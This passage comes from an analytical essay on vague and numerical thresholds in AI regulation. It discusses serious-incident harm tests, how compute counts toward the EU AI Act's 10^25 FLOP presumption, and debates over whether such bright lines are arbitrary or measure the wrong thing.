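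*Lachaux* does not bind EU authorities, but they also have to decide first whether harm must actually occur. A serious incident is defined as one that "leads to" serious harm, which seems to require actual consequences, as in *Lachaux*. Dangerous medical advice that every user ignored would then not be a serious incident. It could still matter under Article 5, which also covers harm that is only reasonably likely.

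### What each technique does to the borderline cases

Lawmakers, regulators and courts use five main techniques to make harm terms easier to apply.

| Technique | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor list | The five considerations for "significant harm" | Cases where every factor points strongly the same way | Nearly all the original borderline cases |
| Examples | A heart attack is significant harm and a bruise is not. | Cases that closely resemble an example or are more extreme | Cases between the examples |
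| Numerical floor | Property damage must exceed 5 percent of the price. | Everything at or below the number | Everything above it |
| Deeming rule | A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. | Every clear case of the stated condition | Borderline cases of the condition itself, such as "profiling" |
| Precedent | A court rules that a ten-day illness was serious harm. | Illnesses that are at least as bad in every respect | Milder illnesses, and harms of a different kind |

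The invented figures from the chatbot case show how factor lists, regulations and court rulings can work together. Suppose illnesses lasting 169 to 312 hours are borderline, which gives 144 possible lengths in whole hours. A factor list leaves all of them borderline, though officials who consider the same factors may disagree less. If a regulation then sets a floor of 200 hours, 112 lengths remain borderline. If a court later holds that 240 hours is serious harm, only the 39 lengths from 201 to 239 hours remain borderline.

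An epistemicist might object that the hidden boundary could be at 180 hours, so the floor would exclude some serious harm. This matters to the provider if the floor appears only in Commission guidance, because a court could disregard the guidance and apply the ordinary meaning of "serious". If the floor is in binding law, it replaces that ordinary meaning, so the objection doesn't affect the provider.

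A deeming rule works best when its condition is much clearer than the term it replaces. Data protection law defines "profiling", so that term is probably clearer than "significant risk of harm". The link to "severe" disruption under NIS2 helps less, because "severe" is about as vague as "serious".

### When harms differ in kind

Most of the examples so far vary only the length of one person's illness. Real harms also differ in how severe they are, how many people they affect and whether the victims recover. Suppose one chatbot's advice causes a user to lose her sense of smell permanently, and another's puts 300 users in bed for two days each. An official might not know which incident is more serious, even with everyone's complete medical records.

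When we don't know whether ten days of illness is enough, only the position of the line is in doubt, because eleven days of the same illness is obviously worse than ten. With the two chatbots, we also don't know which incident is worse. They don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, an extra hour of illness for each of the 300 users would make the second incident more serious, but most people who were unsure before would still be unsure.

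Some philosophers conclude that neither of two such harms is worse than the other, and that they are not equally bad either. John Broome argues instead that it is vague which is worse. If he is right, harms are difficult to weigh because "more serious than" is vague, not just "serious". A legislature could then set an exact threshold for each kind of harm and still leave it vague how to weigh one kind against another.

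A rule's purpose can also help more here than when cases differ along a single dimension. Incident reporting is meant to give early warning, and 300 similar illnesses are strong evidence of a fault that will harm others, so a regulator has good reason to want that report more urgently. A court awarding compensation might reasonably give more weight to the woman's permanent loss of smell.

Lawmakers can avoid weighing factors against each other by joining separate thresholds with "or" or "and". California uses "or", which produces some strange results. An incident that seriously injures 51 people is above the threshold, but one that kills 50 people and destroys exactly $1 billion of property is not, because it exceeds neither number. The AI Act's "serious and irreversible" test for infrastructure uses "and". A nationwide power cut that engineers fully repair after three weeks would not meet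 that test, however much damage it did in the meantime. The provider would still have to report any deaths the power cut caused.

California's restriction to a single incident also excludes harm that accumulates. A model that contributed to one death in each of 60 unconnected incidents would not reach the threshold of 50. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the Commission's draft on serious incidents, arguing that it assumes one system causes one event. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose, without anyone arranging it. Each driver's loss would have been small, and no single price change would look like a serious incident.

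Officials can still decide some cases without weighing one factor against another. If a court has held that ten days of incapacity in a healthy adult was serious harm, then twelve days of the same illness in a child is serious too, because it is at least as bad in every respect. That ruling doesn't settle the case of the lost sense of smell, which is permanent but would not keep anyone in bed.

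## How precise is a compute cut-off?

The phrase "greater than 10^25" in the EU AI Act's compute threshold has no borderline cases. A model whose training took exactly 10^25 floating-point operations is not above the threshold, and one more operation would put it above. But the Act applies this number to the computation "used for its training", and developers do a lot of computing that is only loosely connected with training. They generate text for a model to learn from, run experiments that fail, test unfinished versions, and adjust models after release. The same model can be above or below the threshold depending on how much of this work counts.

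### The numbers in the law

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities. Its provider then has extra duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must also amend the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary.

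American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also required reports to the federal government on models above that figure, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

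These texts say little about which computing to count. California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", but does not mention the computing used to generate training data. The executive order had no rule for what to count.

### Which operations count

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The narrowest count of training compute would include only the operations that contribute directly to those adjustments. The EU's count is wider and includes all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, according to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles. The recital's examples are pre-training (the long first stage of learning from a huge body of data), fine-tuning (later training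 for particular tasks or behaviour) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a computer).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a general rule that developers should count all computing that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission thinks a complete list of what counts is not feasible because methods vary so much and change so quickly, but it decides some specific cases.

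| Type of computing | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training weights (parameters) that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from (distillation) | No |
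| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores outputs | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming that are purely diagnostic | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No |

Erben and colleagues had recommended a similar "inclusionary-by-default" approach, which counts all compute that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, unless a clear criterion excludes it. They admit that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. Reasoning models had since appeared, and their developers, apart from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had published little about how they divided up their compute.

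The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data from a developer's total, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. This is a good reason to excuse a developer that collects text from the web, but a poor reason to excuse one that generated the data itself and knows how much compute that took. Read literally, the exclusion would have the odd result of letting a developer lower its total by publishing its own synthetic data.

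The treatment of distillation is also generous. Suppose a developer has a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If it continues training that model for another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If it instead spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP training a new model on the old one's outputs, it counts only that amount and the compute used to generate the outputs, even though the new model's abilities come largely from the old one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a covered model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

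Fine-tuning a model after release raises the question of whether the result is still the same model. The European Commission says it is currently "hard to define a good boundary" between a modified version and a new model. For now, it treats every version that a developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, whatever name the developer sells it under. So a model released at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP could remain below the threshold after two updates of 3 × 10^23 FLOP each, then cross it with a third update of the same size.

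### Two ways to estimate the total

Nobody counts 10^25 operations one at a time. The European Commission lets developers choose their own method of estimating, and describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's theoretical peak in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak it achieves. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If 10,000 H100s run for 27 days at 40 percent of their peak, they perform about 9.2 × 10^24 operations.

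The result depends heavily on U, which varies during a run and which developers may have to guess beforehand. If U were 45 percent, the same chips would perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations in the same time.

The architecture-based method starts from the design of the model. For large language models of the standard type, called dense transformers, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counted again each time the model goes through them. The 6 comes from the way such a model learns. To process one token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total. The formula would overstate the total for a model that uses only some of its parameters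 for each token.

The Commission allows a margin of 30 percent above or below the figure a developer reports, and the developer judges for itself whether its estimate is accurate enough. An estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP therefore doesn't settle whether the model is above the threshold. If two developers each used exactly 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, one could report 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.5 × 10^25. Both estimates would be within the margin, but only the second would put the model above the threshold.

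The margin is most useful before training ends. Once a dense model is finished, its developer knows the number of parameters and training tokens, so the actual error may be much smaller than the margin.

### A model close to the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 90 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is

6 × (90 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) = 9.18 × 10^24 FLOP

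An estimate of 9.2 × 10^24 floating-point operations is 8 percent below a threshold of 10^25. With a 30 percent margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25.

Suppose also that the developer spent 10^24 FLOP generating synthetic text for this training run and kept only the best tenth, which is included in the 17 trillion tokens. To save memory, its chips also discarded some intermediate results during training and recalculated them when needed. If they repeated each full forward pass (the stage in which the model processes the text), this added about 2 × P × D, or 3.06 × 10^24 operations.

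| What the developer counts | Total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates only | 9.18 × 10^24 | No |
| Also generating the synthetic text it kept | 9.28 × 10^24 | No |
| Also generating the synthetic text it discarded | 1.018 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also the repeated calculations | 1.324 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines require the third count. They exclude repeated calculations but include discarded samples, because the developer could not have selected the best samples without generating the rest. If the developer published its synthetic text, a literal reading of the guidelines would require the count in the first row instead.

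How a model's training compute is counted can also affect other companies. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose a company uses 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify this model. That is more than a third of the lower count, 9.18 × 10^24, but less than a third of the higher one, 1.018 × 10^25, so the company would take on a provider's duties only under the lower count.

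If the modifying company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The second limit is a hundred times lower, so the company would have to know which side of the systemic-risk threshold the original model was on.

### What better records would not settle

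If the developer had perfect monitoring and knew exactly how many operations its chips performed, and for what purpose, the 30 percent margin would disappear. Every row of the table would then have an exact total, but the totals would still differ, because monitoring cannot determine which operations count under the Act.

Part of that choice is about what "used for its training" means, and the recital largely settles this by including data generation. But some cases are still borderline under this broader meaning. Suppose the developer generated its synthetic text in ten batches of 10^23 FLOP each. After each of the first nine, a researcher read some samples, changed the generating model's instructions, and started again. The developer trained only on the tenth batch. The total is 1.018 × 10^25 FLOP if the first nine batches are classed as discarded data, and 9.28 × 10^24 if they are classed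 as failed experiments.

The Commission excludes failed experiments because they improve a model only through lessons that people learn from them. A research team that spends a month on a method, gives it up and tries a different idea has clearly run a failed experiment. A program that generates a hundred samples and keeps the ten with the highest scores has clearly produced discarded data. Between these cases, the human contribution can shrink gradually from a week of study to an hour's reading to a glance at one sample. No single minute of reading seems to turn discarded data into an experiment, so we can construct a sorites argument about a rule whose threshold is an exact number. (If an AI agent drew the lessons, the exclusion would apparently not cover the work at all, since it mentions only humans.)

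On both accounts of vagueness, the 30 percent margin is ordinary ignorance, but the accounts differ on the nine batches. On the epistemic account, "used for its training" has an exact boundary that either includes these batches or leaves them out. The model is therefore on one side of 10^25 or the other, though no log or audit could show which.

On the indeterminacy account, the wording may not settle whether the nine batches count. A supervaluationist would say that some admissible ways of making the wording precise put the total above the threshold and others put it below, so "This model used more than 10^25 operations for its training" is neither true nor false, even though "10^25" is precise. If the same developer had trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the sentence would be true however the developer counted the batches.

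An epistemicist developer could combine its doubt about the totals with its doubt about whether the batches count. Suppose it knew the totals with and without the batches exactly, and only the total with them was above the threshold. If its credence that the batches count was 0.5, its credence that the model is above the threshold would also be 0.5. On the indeterminacy account, this second credence can again only be a prediction of an official decision. On either account, the developer would do well to ask the Commission's AI Office, record its assumptions (as expected under the guidelines anyway) and follow the answer.

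A decision of this kind settles more cases than a ruling on one ten-day illness. If the Commission added a sentence saying that abandoned batches count whenever the developer uses a later batch for the same purpose, every developer could apply it. It would still be unclear exactly what "the same purpose" covers, but fewer cases would be borderline. The Commission expects to change its list as the technology develops, and the Court of Justice could still count compute differently.

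### Notification before the count is complete

The EU threshold is less rigid than it looks, partly because a provider must act before it knows the final compute total. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will.

The European Commission asks developers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts, since they have to allocate chips in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission. If it is below, they should keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. A developer may also have to notify the Commission if it can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". This vague phrase seems to require less certainty than the Act's wording, which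 applies when "it becomes known" that the condition will be met. Erben and colleagues propose notification when a developer commits resources to pre-training, and say that regulators need to clarify how certain the developer must be.

In the worked example, a developer that had planned all its synthetic data from the start should have submitted its notification before training. One that decided to generate the data halfway through would have had two weeks to notify after learning that the total would pass 10^25. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, so either developer would report 1.0 × 10^25, the same number the model has to exceed.

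Article 52 requires providers to notify the European Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities. It does not mention the 10^25 threshold, so the requirement could cover a model below it. But the Commission does not expect providers to notify it of such models, or to carry out the safety and security duties for them, unless it has designated them. In practice, developers of models below the threshold do not have to judge whether their models match "the most advanced".

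### Arguing out of the presumption, and designation below it

A provider above the threshold can submit arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The usual argument would be that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, which should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the model's total compute exceeds 10^25. The developer of the 90-billion-parameter model would therefore have a better chance than one whose model used ten times as much compute.

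Providers cannot avoid the classification by citing their safeguards, because the Commission considers that even a well-guarded model still poses the risk the safeguards address. The extra duties continue while providers wait for an answer. If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

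The Commission says that the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" will change as models improve. If the threshold stays at 10^25 while the leading models improve, it should become easier to show that a model just above the threshold does not match them.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as equivalent to those above it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for this decision to rest on an overall assessment of several criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the Act's annex, begins its list with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the amount of training compute, which the Commission may infer from the estimated cost, time or energy consumption of training. The recital also mentions evaluations of capabilities, the number of users and access to tools. Neither the annex nor the recital weights these criteria, so designation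 raises the same difficulty as the factor list for "significant harm".

Crossing 10^25 therefore mainly changes who has to act first. A provider just above the threshold has the extra duties immediately and must argue that they should not apply. A provider just below it has none of these duties until the Commission informs it of a designation, and it can ask for a reassessment six months later. If the nine batches are a borderline case, it is undecided which of these two positions the developer is in.

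It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model as having systemic risk. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page about the powers it gained in August 2026, mentions no designated model. Nobody has confirmed a third-party claim that the Commission designated one in May 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which are not designations, to model providers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but it did not name the recipients.

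### A number that gives way

The Commission uses a second, much less rigid compute threshold to decide whether a model is "general-purpose". The Act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but both parts of this definition are vague. Under the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission says this is "not an absolute rule", so a model can exceptionally meet the criterion but be too narrow to qualify, or qualify without meeting it.

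For example, a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, so the developer has no presumption to rebut. At 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, a provider remains bound until the Commission accepts its arguments.

The European Commission counts compute differently for the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP thresholds. For a model without systemic risk, it defines "training compute" as only the computing that directly contributes to parameter updates. So a model that used 9 × 10^22 FLOP for updates and 2 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic data is below 10^23. It would be above if the Commission also counted the synthetic data, as it does for the 10^25 threshold.

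The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the amount of compute typically needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, because another recital treats models of at least that size as general. Its own examples show that compute corresponds only loosely to model size. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the threshold, while one with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and exceeds it. The larger model is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but its developer has to judge that without relying on the threshold.

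## Is a bright line arbitrary, and does that count against it?

In the worked example, the developer's total came to 1.018 × 10^25 FLOP once it counted the synthetic text it had discarded. That is less than 2 percent above the EU's threshold, yet it takes on all the extra duties. The developer might well call the threshold arbitrary, which could mean three things. It could mean that the exact figure is arbitrary, since nothing about AI makes 10^25 a better choice than 1.02 × 10^25. It could mean that the order of magnitude is arbitrary, and the threshold should be nearer 10^24 or 10^26. Or it could mean that training compute is the wrong thing to measure, wherever the threshold is.

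These are separate complaints. Raising the threshold by 2 percent would satisfy this developer, but a developer just above the new line could then make the same complaint. Raising it tenfold might put it in a sensible range, but regulators could still be measuring the wrong thing.

### The exact figure

The usual defence of an exact figure comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). The US Supreme Court had struck down a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages that applied only to loans of more than five years. Holmes argued that the law has to mark a point between extremes such as night and day, or childhood and maturity. Any such point looks arbitrary, because one slightly to either side would have done nearly as well. But since there must be a point, and no logic or mathematics can fix it, he thought courts should accept the legislature's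 choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

Holmes's defence works well for a choice between 10^25 and 1.02 × 10^25. It does not protect a threshold set in the wrong region, which could be very wide of the mark. Nor does it help much if the legislature measured the wrong thing. That is closer to the majority's concern in the Kentucky case, where they saw no relevant difference between long and short loans.

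Having no reason for the exact figure can even be a mild advantage. Suppose lawmakers had set the threshold at 2.2 × 10^25 so that a favoured company's model, at 2.1 × 10^25, would fall below it. The threshold would be worse because of that reason. A round number is at least easy to remember, and it gives people little cause to suspect favouritism.

The philosopher Diana Raffman argued in 2016 that the difficulty of drawing a line comes from continuous phenomena rather than from imprecise words like "large" and "serious". Suppose a language had a separate, precise word for each length of incapacity, in whole hours, from 24 to 1,440. Its speakers would have no vague word for serious illness, but their legislature would still have to decide which of the 1,417 words triggers a report. It could state its choice exactly but would find it just as hard to justify.

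Raffman's diagnosis seems right, although a line on a continuous scale is not always arbitrary. Temperature is continuous, but a rule about icy roads has a good reason to mention 0°C. Lawmakers have difficulty when nothing important changes at any particular point on the scale, as seems to be the case with training compute. If a dangerous ability reliably appeared at a certain number of operations, the threshold could go there, but no such number is known.

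The legal scholar Adam Kolber raises an objection that Holmes does not answer. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), he calls a law smooth if a gradual change in the facts produces a gradual change in the legal result, and bumpy if a small change in the facts can produce a large one. He thinks many laws are bumpy without good reason. A developer whose model used 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP has the extra duties, but one whose model used 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP does not. If risk rises gradually with compute, the two models are almost equally risky, and it is hard to see why the burdens should differ so much.

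Holmes explains why the line is here and not slightly further along. Kolber asks why so much should depend on which side of it a developer falls. Moving the line does not answer him, because another pair of developers would then be in the same position. Holmes could answer him only if a line were unavoidable, and even Kentucky could have avoided one by charging a tax that rose with each year of the loan.

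Whether AI law can avoid this bumpiness depends on the duty. A developer either notifies the Commission or does not, so that duty must begin at a specific point, but the amount of testing required could increase gradually with compute. Kolber's objection therefore seems strong against the expensive duties but weak against notification, which costs a developer little if it has already estimated its compute. The EU's rule is also less bumpy than it looks because providers can rebut the presumption.

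### Does a vague word avoid the charge?

The EU could have tried to avoid these problems by dropping the number and imposing the duties on models with "very large" training runs, just as it requires reports of "serious" harm without naming a number of hours.

If the epistemic account is correct, replacing a numerical threshold with "very large" changes very little. The term would still have an exact boundary, and two models that differed by a single operation could fall on opposite sides of it, with the same legal consequences as under a numerical rule. In one respect the boundary would be more arbitrary than 10^25, because no legislator would have chosen it or could defend it. It would just be harder to complain about, because no developer could find out that it had missed the boundary by one operation.

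On the indeterminacy account, a vague term has no hidden boundary, but an official who decides a borderline case has to draw one, at least for that case. Her choice of an exact hour is as arbitrary as a number in a statute, and she makes it after the provider has acted.

A supporter of vague standards could answer that, before officials decide a case, the provider's expected burden rises gradually with the length of the illness, as Kolber would want. For example, a provider might think there is a 20 percent chance that officials will call 200 hours of incapacity serious, and a 22 percent chance for 205 hours. This might encourage sensible precautions, since preventing even a few hours of illness always lowers the expected burden. But officials must still decide in each case whether the provider has to report. If two officials use their discretion differently, providers with identical cases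 will get opposite results, which is harder to defend than opposite results in cases that differ by one hour.

The advantage of a standard is that officials can consider pain and lasting damage as well as hours. This helps if the legislature would otherwise have measured the wrong thing, but it doesn't make an exact boundary any less arbitrary.

### How many models are above the line?

The second complaint is about the region, and its strength depends heavily on how many models are above the threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it thinks used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it cannot confidently rule out. The list stops at mid-2025, so the current total is probably higher. The list counts releases built on the same training run as one model, much as the European Commission does.

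Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33. It infers from performance and developers' resources that the other eight, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are above 10^25. Counting how many of the 25 would meet other thresholds shows how much the exact figure matters compared with the general range it falls in.

| Possible threshold | Models estimated to be at or above it |
|---|---|
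| 10^25 FLOP | 25 |
| 1.02 × 10^25 | 23 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 10^26 | 2 |

The threshold's order of magnitude matters far more than its exact value. Raising it tenfold would remove 23 of the 25 models, while raising it by 2 percent would remove only Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, which were doubtful cases anyway. The developer reported about 10^25 for Inflection-2, and the Act requires more than that. It said Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 because it assumes that a better model would not have used less compute than its predecessor.

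Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to grow quickly. They projected the total computing power available for AI and assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval from 103 to 306. For 10^26, the American threshold, the median is 81.

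Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and also finds rapid growth. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after the current data centres are finished, and 528 in its aggressive scenario.

These forecasts do not directly predict how many models the EU will regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act would not apply to a model available only in China, for example, and that some companies could come under it by modifying other developers' models. But Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is far fewer than even the low end of the forecast range. Based on the figures in the table, and allowing for the eight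 models without estimates, a threshold between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 would have picked out close to that number in mid-2025.

### Should the EU raise the figure?

Whether the threshold is in the wrong region depends on whether it is meant to catch models with a fixed level of dangerous ability or models close to the current leaders. Having 165 models above it is not a problem in itself, because if every one of them could help someone build a biological weapon, the EU would have good reason to regulate them all.

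The two aims require the threshold to move in opposite directions. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right threshold for both at the end of 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year (an invented rate), then after three years a model can reach the 2023 level with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, and a threshold based on that level should fall to that figure. If the largest training runs meanwhile grow fourfold every year, which is roughly their recent rate, a threshold that tracks them should rise to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 512 times the other figure.

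The EU AI Act's definition favours the second aim, because "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a leading model when lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023, was trained with five times the threshold compute, and that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was trained with 46 times the threshold. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP was a plausible rival to the leading models in 2023 but is a much less plausible one now. The complaint about the region therefore seems justified on the Act's own terms, and it gets stronger each year the figure stays the same.

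Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, think it is not obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let developers build more capable models with less compute. But regulators would have reason to raise it if they learned that models just above the threshold pose little risk, or if the rules began to burden companies with modest resources. The right figure also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks, neither of which depends on the size of the leading models.

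The Act does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Under Article 51(3) (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the Commission must amend it "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which can be a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware lets more developers afford to cross any given figure, which can be a reason to raise it. "When necessary" is also vague. A regulator could wait indefinitely for a model that makes an update necessary, because no single new model above 10^25 seems to do so.

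Pressure to raise the figure began before the duties applied. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission can change the number on its own through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative process. It planned to brief member states that September.

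In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although those criteria might have reduced its reliance on compute. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months.

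The Commission does not appear to have changed the figure since then. The July amendments to the Act kept the original timetable for the systemic-risk duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the rule in force in September. The Act's scientific panel discussed its first areas of work in November, including model evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the threshold. That is weak evidence that the Commission is not reviewing the figure, since it could do so without the panel.

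The Commission, which gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026, may narrow the rule in practice without changing the compute threshold. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI thinks regulators should concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models. If the Commission does this, it may never contact a company whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would still have the legal duties, though, and would have to guess whether the Commission counts it among the few.

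A threshold tied to the leading models would not need repeated updates. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models would qualify each year from 2025 to 2028, which is close to what Erben and colleagues recommend. Developers would have to know how much compute the largest run had used, though. Many developers do not publish their training compute, and Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4, for example, is marked "speculative". The threshold would stay at a more sensible level, but developers would find it harder to tell whether their models met it.

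### Is compute the right thing to measure?

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude guide to a model's capabilities and an even cruder guide to its risks. They defend it as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine. Regulators should then use evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. Tests of capability and direct estimates of risk would be better guides, but they are much harder to carry out, and regulators need a filter they can apply before anyone can test the finished model. Compute also tends to rise with cost, so a compute threshold mostly leaves small companies alone.

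Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As *Beyond Training* summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time, and more compute does not always bring more risk. She adds that capability also depends on how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that she misses what thresholds are for, and that existing laws mostly use them as a filter.

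This is a reasonable reply to part of her argument. If a filter catches a harmless model, evaluation can show that it is harmless, and the main burden is doing the evaluation. But a filter can also miss a dangerous model, which may then go unevaluated. The EU can designate models below the threshold, but only if it notices them. So even if compute is just a filter, it matters a lot how often highly capable models fall below the line.

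One did so in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. By DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a third of the EU threshold. The further training that produced R1 would have had to use twice as much compute again to bring the total to 10^25. Epoch thinks o1 was above the threshold, though it has no numerical estimate. The filter thus seems to have separated two models of similar ability, and to have missed one that regulators would surely have wanted to examine.

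Epoch's data suggest that compute was still informative on average. Epoch tested its method of estimating compute from test scores on models whose compute it knew. It left out each model in turn and predicted that model's compute from its scores and the pattern among the others. The predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Meta's Llama-3 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 but scored like one trained with 2.6 × 10^25.

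An average error of 2.2 is small enough to distinguish a typical model at 10^24 from one at 10^26, but far too large to distinguish 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25. This supports both Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a coarse filter and Kolber's objection to treating the developers on either side of the line so differently. The test also makes compute look somewhat more reliable than it is, because Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama-3 family and did not apply the method to "reasoning" models such as o1, which do a lot of extra computing while they answer.

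Training after the main run weakens the link further. Heim and Koessler say fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the main run's compute, but they cite estimates that improvements made after that run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model whose main run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and whose fine-tuning used another 9 × 10^22 would total 9.09 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the improvements were worth a fivefold increase, it would perform like an unimproved model that had used 4.5 × 10^25. The EU counts fine-tuning towards the total, but the extra 1 percent barely reflects gains of that size.

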